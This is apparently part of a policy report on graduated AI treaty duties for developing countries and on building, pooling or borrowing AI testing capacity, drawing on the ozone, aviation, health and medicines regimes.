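If a refrigerator factory would have spent $1 million on a new production line anyway, and a CFC-free line costs $1.4 million, the incremental cost is $0.4 million. Developing and richer countries have balanced representation on the committee that runs the fund. If the parties can't reach consensus on a funding decision, the decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of each group. The parties refill the fund every three years, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

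The treaty also lets a developing country declare that it has taken all practicable steps but cannot comply because the promised finance or technology was inadequate. The other parties must then consider its case at their next meeting before they can start the non-compliance procedure against it.

Developing countries began to freeze their CFC use in 1999. By then, the fund had paid about $900 million to more than 110 of them for projects meant to phase out over half of their consumption, according to edie's *Developing countries begin freeze on CFCs*. They ended nearly all CFC use by their 2010 deadline. The treaty's design only partly explains this, since a limited number of factories made the chemicals and substitutes were available. Scientists can also measure the gases in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one CFC had risen, which suggested undeclared production, and they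 later traced much of the rise to eastern China.

### Aviation: one set of standards and a public score

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has audited how states oversee aviation safety since 1999. Its auditors work through a list of questions, 790 in the 2020 edition, on matters such as aviation law, inspectors' training and accident investigation. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* gives the formula for a country's score:

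Effective implementation (%) = satisfactory answers / applicable questions × 100

If 700 of the questions apply to a country and it satisfies 490 of them, it scores 70%. Anyone can compare countries in ICAO's online viewer, *Safety Audit Results*. To raise its score, a country has to correct a problem and send evidence, which ICAO checks.

Between 2014 and 2024 the average score of 159 states rose from 62.5% to 68.7%. The gains were larger for laws, organisation and training than for enforcement. The score for technical staff's qualifications and training rose by almost 15 points, while the score for resolving safety problems rose by only two. In western and central Africa, the score for aviation law reached 83%, but the score for resolving safety problems was only 36%. It seems easier for audits to improve the parts of a system that officials can document than the parts that bring them into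 conflict with airlines.

ICAO sees a positive effect from the audit programme because 50 repeat audits gave a higher score than the previous audit. But 39 gave a lower score, and with no similar unaudited states for comparison, it is hard to say how much the programme contributed. Fatal accidents have fallen since 1999, though ICAO also credits better technology and other safety measures.

Nigeria's case is more encouraging. Aviation Metric's *Nigeria's NCAA fails ICAO audit, gets 70%* reported that the country scored 70.12% in 2023, below the 75% pass mark. ICAO sent a team to check the corrections in April 2026, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), and Logistafrica's *Nigeria* reports that the score rose to 91.45%. The bad public result may have helped prompt the corrections, though Nigeria also had an established aviation authority that could make them.

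A poor audit score does not entitle a state to funding. ICAO can't ground an airline, but other governments can refuse to let it land, and the European Union bans carriers from countries whose oversight it considers inadequate. The audits are slow. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) reports 20 audit activities in 2025, with 2,862 new findings and only 985 closed. Six states, including Somalia and Tuvalu, had still not been audited by the end of 2024.

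### Health: one deadline for everyone

The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations of 2005 require every state to be able to detect, assess, report and respond to public health emergencies. Bartolini (2020) points out in *The Failure of 'Core Capacities' under the WHO International Health Regulations* that these "core capacities" are the same for developing countries as for all other states. The reasoning was the weakest-link argument that protection against disease has to be universal.

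States had five years from June 2007 to comply. They could ask for two more years, and then for another two in exceptional circumstances. WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2015) records what happened:

| Date | Said they met the requirements | Asked for more time | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2012 | 42 of 193 | 118 | 33 |
| November 2014 | 64 of 193 | 81 | 48 had not told WHO their intentions |

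A table on ICAO's website shows that none of the 47 states in WHO's African region and none of the 11 in South-East Asia met the 2012 deadline without an extension. In Europe, fewer than half did (23 of 55).

According to the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), a state seeking a second extension had to apply in writing at least four months ahead and explain its exceptional circumstances. WHO's review committee nevertheless advised granting every request, including future ones, whether or not the state had sent an adequate plan. Refusing requests during the Ebola epidemic would have done little to build laboratories, but granting them all weakened the deadline. The committee itself said that one obstacle to progress was the attention given to extensions at the expense of expanding capacities.

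The last extensions ended in 2016. Bartolini notes that WHO's head reported that many countries still lacked the capacities, but did not name those countries. The regulations call for states to help one another but set up no fund to pay for the core capacities. They also describe many of these capacities so loosely that a ministry could not easily tell when it had done enough. Amended regulations took effect in September 2025 and apply to 182 of the 196 parties, according to WHO. They add a committee of states to follow implementation.

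### Who decides, for how long and with whose money

| Treaty system | Who decides that a country is not ready | When the delay ends | Money | What follows failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | The country itself | On a date it chooses, with extensions | Assistance, but no fixed sum | Expert review, and possibly a trade dispute after a protected period |
| Ozone | A consumption threshold | On dates in the treaty | A fund pays agreed extra costs | Help, a caution or the loss of some treaty rights |
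| Aviation | ICAO's auditors | No standard delay, but states may declare differences | No entitlement | A lower public score and possible flight restrictions |
| Health | The country applies and WHO's head decides | 2016, after two extensions | General duty to cooperate | Little, and WHO did not name the states |

A government knows its own weaknesses best, but it gains time or money by exaggerating them. The ozone threshold avoids this problem because customs records and factory output show roughly how many kilograms of ozone-depleting substances a country uses. AI oversight has no comparable unit of measurement, and the readiness indexes are too crude to determine each country's duties. Audits are the most informative method but are probably too slow for AI. At 20 activities a year, ICAO would need almost ten years to reach each of its 193 members once.

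An end date also needs funding or penalties to support it. The health deadline was firm, but states that missed it had received too little money to comply and faced no penalty for failing. The ozone dates came with a fund, and its donors knew that if they paid too little, developing countries would have an accepted excuse for missing those dates. That link between duty and money looks like the most valuable feature to copy, although four cases from very different fields can't prove it. Replacing a chemical in a factory is also simpler than building a public health system.

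For AI, a reasonable mixture would let each country propose its own starting level, as in trade agreements, and have independent experts check any request for money. The treaty would set final deadlines. An annual test with public results would replace most of the audits.

### What recent AI proposals borrow

The proposal closest to this idea is in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025), a report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. It recommends a "differentiated responsibility-sharing mechanism" that would assign duties by level of development, technological capacity and existing governance. It cites the WTO's special treatment of developing countries and the climate convention's principle of common but differentiated responsibilities. The recommendation doesn't specify thresholds or dates, the details governments would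 fight over. The report also points to the health regulations as a model for early warning and to aviation as a model for common standards and continuous oversight, but warns against simply copying older institutions.

Other proposals use the same treaties for purposes other than adjusting duties to each country's capacity. *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) draws on civil aviation, nuclear and climate governance to design an expert body. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites the Montreal Protocol and arms control treaties as precedents for limiting frontier development.

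### One reporting duty at three levels

Suppose a treaty on serious AI incidents takes effect on 1 January 2028. Alder is a rich country that hosts a frontier AI developer. Birch is a middle-income country whose cybersecurity agency has eight specialists. Cedar is a poor country where two officials handle all computer incidents.

By 1 April 2028, all three must meet a minimum duty. Each names a contact point that answers at any hour, passes credible reports to other affected states within 24 hours, and keeps a record of them. The model is the health regulations' national focal point, which has to be able to alert WHO within 24 hours of identifying a possible international emergency, according to AMPEID's *International Health Regulations (IHR) 2005*. The remaining duties differ:

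| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must report serious incidents | 1 April 2028 | 1 January 2029 | 1 July 2029 in health and payments, 1 July 2030 in all sectors |
| The state must investigate them | 1 April 2028 | 1 July 2029 | 1 January 2031, with foreign experts if necessary |
| Automatic extension of the later dates | None | 6 months | 12 months |
| Support | Pays into a fund | Training and a secure reporting system | All agreed incremental costs, including salaries |

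Cedar now spends $50,000 a year on its two officials. To meet the full duty, it needs five officials at $25,000 each, plus $60,000 for training and a secure system, for a total of $185,000 a year. The incremental cost is $135,000 a year. If 60 countries were in Cedar's position, the fund would need about $8.1 million a year, a small sum for the governments that host frontier developers. The fund should pay salaries for several years and then reduce its share gradually, because Cedar can't keep staff if the grant ends as soon as they are trained.

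If the grant arrives six months late, Cedar's later deadlines also move back six months, but the minimum duty isn't delayed. Delays of all kinds could total no more than two years, after which independent experts would decide whether Cedar needs more money, a simpler duty or a public warning.

Imagine that in May 2028 an AI agent that makes payments for bank customers, run by a company in Alder, starts sending money to the wrong accounts in Cedar. Cedar's banks don't yet have to report, but one of them calls the contact point. The official there doesn't need to know what went wrong. She alerts Alder, which can demand the company's logs, and Birch, whose banks use the same agent and can switch it off before they lose money. Alder must then send its findings back to Cedar.

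Checking the minimum duty would cost almost nothing. Once a year, the treaty's secretariat could send every contact point an unannounced test report and publish how long each took to reply. Alder should get the same test, because a rich country can also fail to reply.

### Fast models and private knowledge

AI changes too quickly for the older timetables. If developers replace their models every six months, a ten-year delay like the one for CFCs would cover about twenty generations of models, and Cedar's three years would cover six. But a duty to report stolen money or an injured patient does not depend on which model caused the harm. The list of reportable events will need changes, which governments could make by vote. Parties to the Montreal Protocol can already tighten controls on listed chemicals this way, without each state ratifying the change.

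However, faster models do not speed up hiring or lawmaking. A treaty that demanded full investigations from Cedar within six months would probably repeat the experience of the health regulations, so the early duty has to be small enough for one or two officials to carry out.

The other difference is that private companies hold most of the evidence. Under the ozone treaty, a government could count production and imports on its own territory. Cedar's government can't see the logs of a model that runs in Alder, however well it trains its staff. The treaty should therefore adjust duties to capacity for states but not for large developers. From the first day, Alder would have to make its companies report serious incidents to the contact point of every country affected, including Cedar. Small firms could use simpler reporting forms.

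### Whether a grace period creates a haven

A long grace period could attract the activity that most needs watching. A developer might run risky tests in a Cedar data centre because no law there would require it to report an escape until July 2030. Suppose authorities learn of 60% of serious incidents in countries with the full duty and 10% in countries with a grace period. If 10 of every 100 incidents happen in grace-period countries, authorities learn of 55 in total. If companies move and 40 of every 100 happen in those countries, authorities learn of only 40 in total, even though every state is obeying the treaty.

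This danger is real, but it should be judged against the present, when a company can already move to a country without rules aimed at general-purpose AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that South Africa had no such rules and had withdrawn its draft national AI policy in April 2026. It also concludes that the Council of Europe convention adds no duties aimed at general-purpose AI for the countries that sign it. Moving abroad also costs money, and a company has less reason to do it to avoid a reporting form than to avoid a ban or a large fine.

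Two rules could close much of the remaining gap. The first would extend Alder's reporting law to its companies' tests abroad, so that a test in Cedar would count as if it had taken place in Alder. The second would impose the full reporting duty from the start on every data centre with more than 1,000 AI chips, so that Cedar could keep its grace period for clinics and banks without offering it to frontier developers. Similarly, the Montreal Protocol on ozone gave poor countries more time but limited their consumption of the controlled chemicals in the meantime. The protocol also restricts trade in those chemicals with states outside the treaty. The equivalent for AI would be to bar providers based in non-member states from selling to members' public bodies, although that might harm a poor country's small firms more than a large foreign company.

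Neither rule would catch an anonymous group that runs an altered open-weight model on a few rented servers, because the group has no home regulator and uses too few chips to reach the limit. Only a victim or a server company is likely to report it, so the minimum duty matters more in Cedar than the later duties.

Experience with the health regulations suggests that states can meet a small duty of this kind, though not perfectly. WHO's review committee counted the national focal points among the regulations' main achievements, even though most states were missing the broader requirements. But it found that some focal points lacked the authority to act. In 2025 WHO sent governments 255 requests to verify reports of possible health threats, and they answered 61% of them within 24 hours (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO's Work in Health Emergencies*). Cedar's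 contact point would therefore need at least a deputy, and permission to send a warning abroad without waiting for a minister's signature.

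## Building, pooling and borrowing technical capacity

Extra time helps a state only if it acquires the missing capacity before the time runs out. It can train its own specialists, share specialists with its neighbours, or use existing assessments by foreign bodies. Few states can rely on just one of these, because training is slow, a shared team has to serve several governments, and a foreign assessment may leave out the people who will use the system.

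The shortage is severe in the poorest countries. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said in November 2026 that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have only six (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). There are about 25 low-income countries, so by that count at least three in four have no team.

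### Building a team

A small ministry might begin by hiring five graduates in computing, statistics and law. They could take a course lasting a few months, spend half a year at a foreign testing institute, and then run a first evaluation at home while an experienced tester checks their work. Salaries of $25,000 each would total $125,000 a year, and placements abroad at $20,000 each would add $100,000 in the first year. The team would probably need about two years before it could defend its findings against a developer's specialists.

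Courses for the first stage exist. According to ITU, UNESCO runs a six-month programme in which officials from Africa and small island states work with mentors on a real AI problem in their own country. They learn to use UNESCO's ethical impact assessment and its readiness methodology. These tools can help a ministry decide whether to buy a system, but the officials would have to learn elsewhere how to run thousands of automated conversations with a model.

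Computing is easier to obtain. By late 2025 India's government was offering researchers and companies more than 38,000 AI chips at a subsidised average of about 65 rupees an hour each. A test that used 11 chips for 100 hours would cost about $800, much less than the salaries of the people who designed it. A country that builds its own data centre instead may still depend on Nvidia's chips, American cloud services and OpenAI's models, as Tech Policy Press points out.

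Test questions in local languages are a better investment because testers can use them many times. If F is the cost of writing the questions, v the cost of each run and n the number of runs, then:

Cost per evaluation = F / n + v

If an evaluation's questions cost $30,000 to write and each run costs $3,000, a single run costs $33,000 in total, but ten runs with the same questions cost an average of $6,000 each. The saving lasts only as long as developers don't train their models on the questions.

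Kenya supplied fraud tasks for the institutes' joint test. This is the best evidence that a team of about four people can contribute, even if another institute has to run the test.

### The UN panel's capacity brief

The UN's scientific panel came to a similar view of data in its brief on capacity-building, published just before the AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados. The panel found that data and the rules for managing it have the highest reuse value but receive the least investment, Xinhua reports. It also found that countries can adapt language models at modest cost by using open models, rented computing and carefully selected local data.

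*UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) gives some of the brief's figures. Between April and June 2026, 28.8% of working-age people in the global North used generative AI, compared with 16.2% in the global South. But wealth does not guarantee oversight. Although 83% of OECD members have bodies responsible for AI in the public sector, only 39% require a risk assessment before a public body starts using a system.

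The panel's examples include national training programmes, shared computing and locally developed language resources, according to the UN Innovation Network. Morocco, whose plans Boechat compares with the panel's advice, is trying several of these at once. It aims to train and certify 200,000 people in AI by 2030. In August 2026 it agreed with India to set up a joint commission that would bring Moroccan Arabic and Amazigh into digital public services (Whitehead, 2026, *Morocco and India Form Joint Commission on Language AI*). In September its digital ministry and the French developer Mistral AI announced two tools that recognise Arabic dialects. In October it joined a US-led partnership on the supply chains behind advanced AI (Faouzi, 2026, *Morocco Joins US-Led AI Opportunity Partnership Amid Washington-Beijing Tech Rivalry*).

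Working with India, France and the United States makes Morocco less dependent on any one of them. But these plans mostly concern the use of AI, and none of the targets Boechat lists is for people who can test it. If one in 10,000 trainees learned to evaluate models, Morocco would have 20 evaluators, almost as many as work at Japan's institute.

### Who would pay

UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global fund for AI at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 (UN News, 2026). His target is $3 billion, which he described as less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (Global Issues, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). Only a few technology companies have annual revenue above $300 billion, the level at which his comparison is true.

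The fund was still a proposal in late November, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), and no pledge total seems to be public. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the fund is about to lose its main advocate. In Bridgetown he also called for talks on a common framework for managing AI risks, with support, which would need funding, so that every country could carry it out.

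Contributions would be voluntary. The UN's member states asked Guterres for "innovative voluntary financing options" in 2024, according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* lists several that he proposed, including joint financing with development banks, bonds that raise money now against later pledges, and debt forgiveness for countries that spend the savings on AI capacity. Debt forgiveness may suit regulators best, because it frees money in the national budget every year, which can cover annual salaries. Another option is to pay grants only when a country achieves agreed results. Donors would do better to tie such grants to completed tests and answered complaints than to workshops and strategies.

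Oversight would need only a small part of the fund. If 5% of the $3 billion went to regulators in 60 poor countries over five years, each would receive $500,000 a year, more than enough for the team of five. But oversight would have to compete for money with data centres and training programmes, which are easier for a minister to show to voters.

China and Western governments have their own programmes. A US-led General Assembly resolution on safe AI had more than 120 co-sponsors in March 2024 (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). China followed in July with a resolution on capacity-building, and in September it promised ten training courses and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. It now wants its new organisation, WAICO, to do similar work. The United Kingdom, Canada and other partners announced an £80 million programme for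 AI in Africa in 2023. In 2024 the US State Department and eight companies promised more than $100 million for AI in developing countries, but the current administration puts more emphasis on exporting American AI.

These programmes are difficult to compare because a promised course may last two days or two years, and a company's contribution may be credits for its own products. A government considering an offer could ask whether its officials will be able to test the donor's models when the programme ends.

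### Sharing a team

Eight small states that each spend $75,000 a year on AI oversight could hire one or two people each. If they pooled their budgets, they would have $600,000, enough to hire twelve specialists at $40,000 each and spend $120,000 on tests. The joint team could include a security engineer, a statistician and speakers of several languages, a mix of skills that none of the eight could afford alone.

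Regional bodies differ most in whether they can act against a company:

| Body | Own staff | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | More than 140 | Can demand information, order corrections and impose fines |
| Africa AI Council | Support from Smart Africa's secretariat | None |
| ASEAN AI Safety Network | Secretariat planned for Malaysia | None |
| UN-supported capacity network | Staff of the institutions that take part | None |

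The EU has pooled the most technical capacity. In 2026 it transferred some supervision to the AI Office, so a small member such as Malta doesn't need its own specialists to check whether a large developer's chatbot follows the AI Act's bans and transparency rules. Malta still needs an authority to supervise local firms' systems. The disadvantage is that complaints from Malta compete with those from 26 other countries for the office's attention.

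Smart Africa, an alliance of about 40 African governments, announced the Africa AI Council in 2025. The council's members, who include ministers and outside specialists, can recommend common policies and attract investment but can't give developers orders. ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, endorsed its AI Safety Network in October 2025 for cooperation on research and safety practices. The two bodies could help create shared tests, but at present they mainly bring people together, and each government has to act on the results itself.

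The UN-supported network links training and research institutions. By February 2026, 14 countries had nominated an institution, including Brazil, China, Ethiopia, India, Kenya and Trinidad and Tobago, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*. A ministry could use the network immediately to find a course, but not to find someone to investigate a company.

Regional bodies outside Europe can have real powers. The competition commission of COMESA, a bloc of 21 mostly eastern and southern African states, has reviewed cross-border mergers since 2013 and can fine companies. But creating such a body can take years. African leaders adopted the treaty for an African Medicines Agency in 2019, it took effect in 2021, and the agency appointed its first head only in 2025.

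Medicines regulation also offers a faster arrangement. In 2013 the regulators of Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia began assessing medicines together through a scheme called Zazibona, which other countries in southern Africa have since joined. Officials share the scientific work, but each country makes its own decision under its own law, so no parliament has to transfer any power. Zazibona is probably the best model for a joint AI testing team.

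States can pool their purchasing too. allAfrica reports that Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados agreed that her government should be able to cut off a developer's models in an emergency, and said this had to be "a condition of the sale". A large developer could easily refuse one island, but it would have more to lose by refusing if the whole region asked for the same clause. The eastern Caribbean states have pooled their purchases of medicines since the 1980s.

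### How medicines regulators borrow

A regulator can also use another regulator's work. The World Health Organization (WHO) calls it reliance when an authority gives significant weight to another's assessment but remains responsible for its own decision. Recognition goes further, because the authority accepts the other's decision as its own.

WHO assesses some medicines itself, mainly for diseases common in poorer countries. If the manufacturer consents, WHO confidentially shares its full assessment and inspection reports with national regulators. The manufacturer confirms that it is offering each country the same product WHO assessed, and the regulators aim to decide within 90 days. They do not repeat the laboratory work, but they can still refuse the medicine.

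Rich countries rely on one another as well. Singapore's regulator allows about 270 working days for a full evaluation of a new medicine, but aims to finish in 60 if at least two of its foreign reference agencies have approved it. Singapore's regulator is one of the strongest in Asia, so a regulator that relies on others is not necessarily weak.

Local conditions can still require more evidence. A tablet that keeps for three years in northern Europe may spoil sooner in a hot, humid climate, so Southeast Asian regulators ask for storage tests at 30°C and 75% humidity. A 1998 international guideline also allows regulators to ask for a bridging study, a smaller trial to check whether foreign results apply to their own population.

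When regulators rely on each other's approvals, one regulator's mistake can spread. In 1960 an American official, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in West Germany and the United Kingdom, because she found the safety evidence inadequate. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. If the United States had accepted the foreign approvals, many more children would have been harmed. At least a few regulators have to keep examining products for themselves.

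### A British test and a Caribbean clinic

Consider an island of 200,000 people whose health ministry wants its clinics to use a foreign chatbot. Many patients speak a creole language, and the ministry has one AI specialist. The British AI Security Institute has tested the underlying model.

The specialist should first ask the institute and the developer for the full test report, because a summary may leave out which questions the model failed. Next, she has to confirm that the clinics will get the version the institute tested, with the same filters and settings. This is harder than with a tablet, since a developer can change a chatbot overnight. The contract should therefore require the developer to announce updates and let the ministry keep the old version until it has checked the new one.

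She can then sort the results:

| What the foreign institute tested | What carries over | What the island should check |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons | Nearly everything, for the same version | A small sample of requests in creole, because safeguards may be weaker |
| Refusal of harmful requests in English | The results for English-speaking users | Creole, slang and local scams |
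| Correct doses in English | The test method | Creole questions, local brand names and the medicines that the island stocks |
| Protection of personal data | Technical weaknesses | What the island's own law allows |
| Use of tools in a simulated office | General warnings | The clinic's actual booking and records systems |

The local test can be short. Suppose the British test found wrong doses in 2% of answers, and the ministry wants to know whether the rate in creole is closer to 2% or to 10%. On average, 200 questions would produce 4 errors at the lower rate and 20 at the higher one. If the ministry rejects the chatbot at ten or more errors, it has less than a 1% chance of rejecting a chatbot with a 2% error rate, and less than a 1% chance of accepting one with a 10% rate. Two creole-speaking clinicians who each spent five minutes on every answer would need about 33 hours in total.

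The ministry must then make its own decision, publish its reasons and give patients a way to complain. The British institute has no duty to people on the island and would not answer for a wrong dose there. It may also lose its access to the model or stop publishing, as the American centre did, so the ministry would be safer if it had agreements with two institutes.

A foreign certificate that covers only the developer's procedures would give the specialist nothing to compare with her 200 questions.

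### Dependence on donors

Recent evidence supports the objection that foreign help creates dependence. In early 2025 the US government froze foreign aid and within weeks cancelled most of the programmes of its development agency, USAID. A regulator that paid its engineers through one of the cancelled programmes would have lost them. Donors can also influence a regulator without cutting its funding, because officials may hesitate to investigate a company from the country that pays their salaries.

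Yet refusing foreign money would leave some states with no regulator at all, and they would still depend on foreign developers. A better safeguard is to agree from the start on how the grant will end. If a regulator costs $185,000 a year and the donor's share falls from 80% to 20% over five years, the government's annual payment rises from $37,000 to $148,000. The schedule gives the finance ministry time to plan, and a missed first payment, when the amount is still small, is an early warning. Pooling several donors' money in one fund, as the ozone treaty does, would also make it harder for any one donor to apply pressure.

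### When trained staff leave

AI companies can easily outbid a ministry for its best people. If a share *a* of a team leaves every year and the ministry replaces them, the share with at least two years' experience settles at:

(1 − a)²

If 30% of a ten-person team leaves each year, only about five members will have at least two years' experience on the team. If 10% leave, about eight will. Keeping staff can therefore add as much expertise as a larger training budget. To keep specialists, a ministry can pay them outside the normal civil service scale, as the United Kingdom does. It can also require staff to repay part of their training costs if they leave within two years, though this may put off good applicants.

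A country can still benefit from an official who leaves for a local bank or hospital, because she may notice an AI fault there and know whom to call. A move to a company she has been investigating is worse, because the prospect of the job may have affected her work. A waiting period of about a year would reduce that risk, but a small state may have to pay her during it.

### When companies help write the rules

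Nigeria is a prominent case of company influence. The Google paper that guided the country's 2025 AI strategy recommended cloud services, which would benefit Google's cloud business.

Chowdhury and Das cite the journal Just Security for the $2.1 million that Google reportedly committed to the strategy. The figure matches the 3 billion naira that Google said in December 2025 it would give nonprofit organisations for AI skills and online safety in Nigeria. If this is the same money, it came after the strategy and paid for training that supported the strategy's aims, not for writing it, which would make it a weak example of a company buying a policy. The influence of the cloud paper is a separate and more serious matter, because a company can shape a policy with free advice.

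Developers know things that governments need to know, such as how their models fail and what a test would cost, so excluding them would produce worse rules. A ministry can limit their influence by writing the first draft itself, publishing every company's comments and payments, and getting an estimate of what the alternatives would cost from at least one adviser with no product to sell. It should also avoid relying on one company for both its training and its computing. Eight ministries in a region can share an independent adviser that none could afford alone.

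### What one year and five years could bring

| Remedy | Rough cost to one small state | Within one year | Within five years | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | $225,000 in the first year | Officials in training and a first local test with outside help | A team that designs and defends its own tests | Trained people leave |
| Pooling | $75,000 a year | Shared test questions and a common purchasing clause | A joint testing team, and a regional regulator only if governments ratify a treaty quickly | Members compete for the team's time |
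| Borrowing | $35,000 a year | First decisions based on foreign reports and short local tests | Regular access to full reports and checks after each update | The foreign body may be wrong or stop its work |

These costs are rough and assume low salaries. The order is more certain than the amounts. A state can borrow within months, while a team takes years to train and a treaty may take longer. But borrowing does less to reduce a state's dependence, and it works badly unless someone at home can read a test report and notice what is missing. The island's specialist is therefore a sensible first hire whether the state builds, pools or borrows. In her first year she could write the rules for accepting foreign tests, prepare the 200 creole questions and agree with neighbouring islands to share them. She would need colleagues by the fifth year, because if she left before she had any, the ministry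 would have no one who could interpret the answers to those questions.
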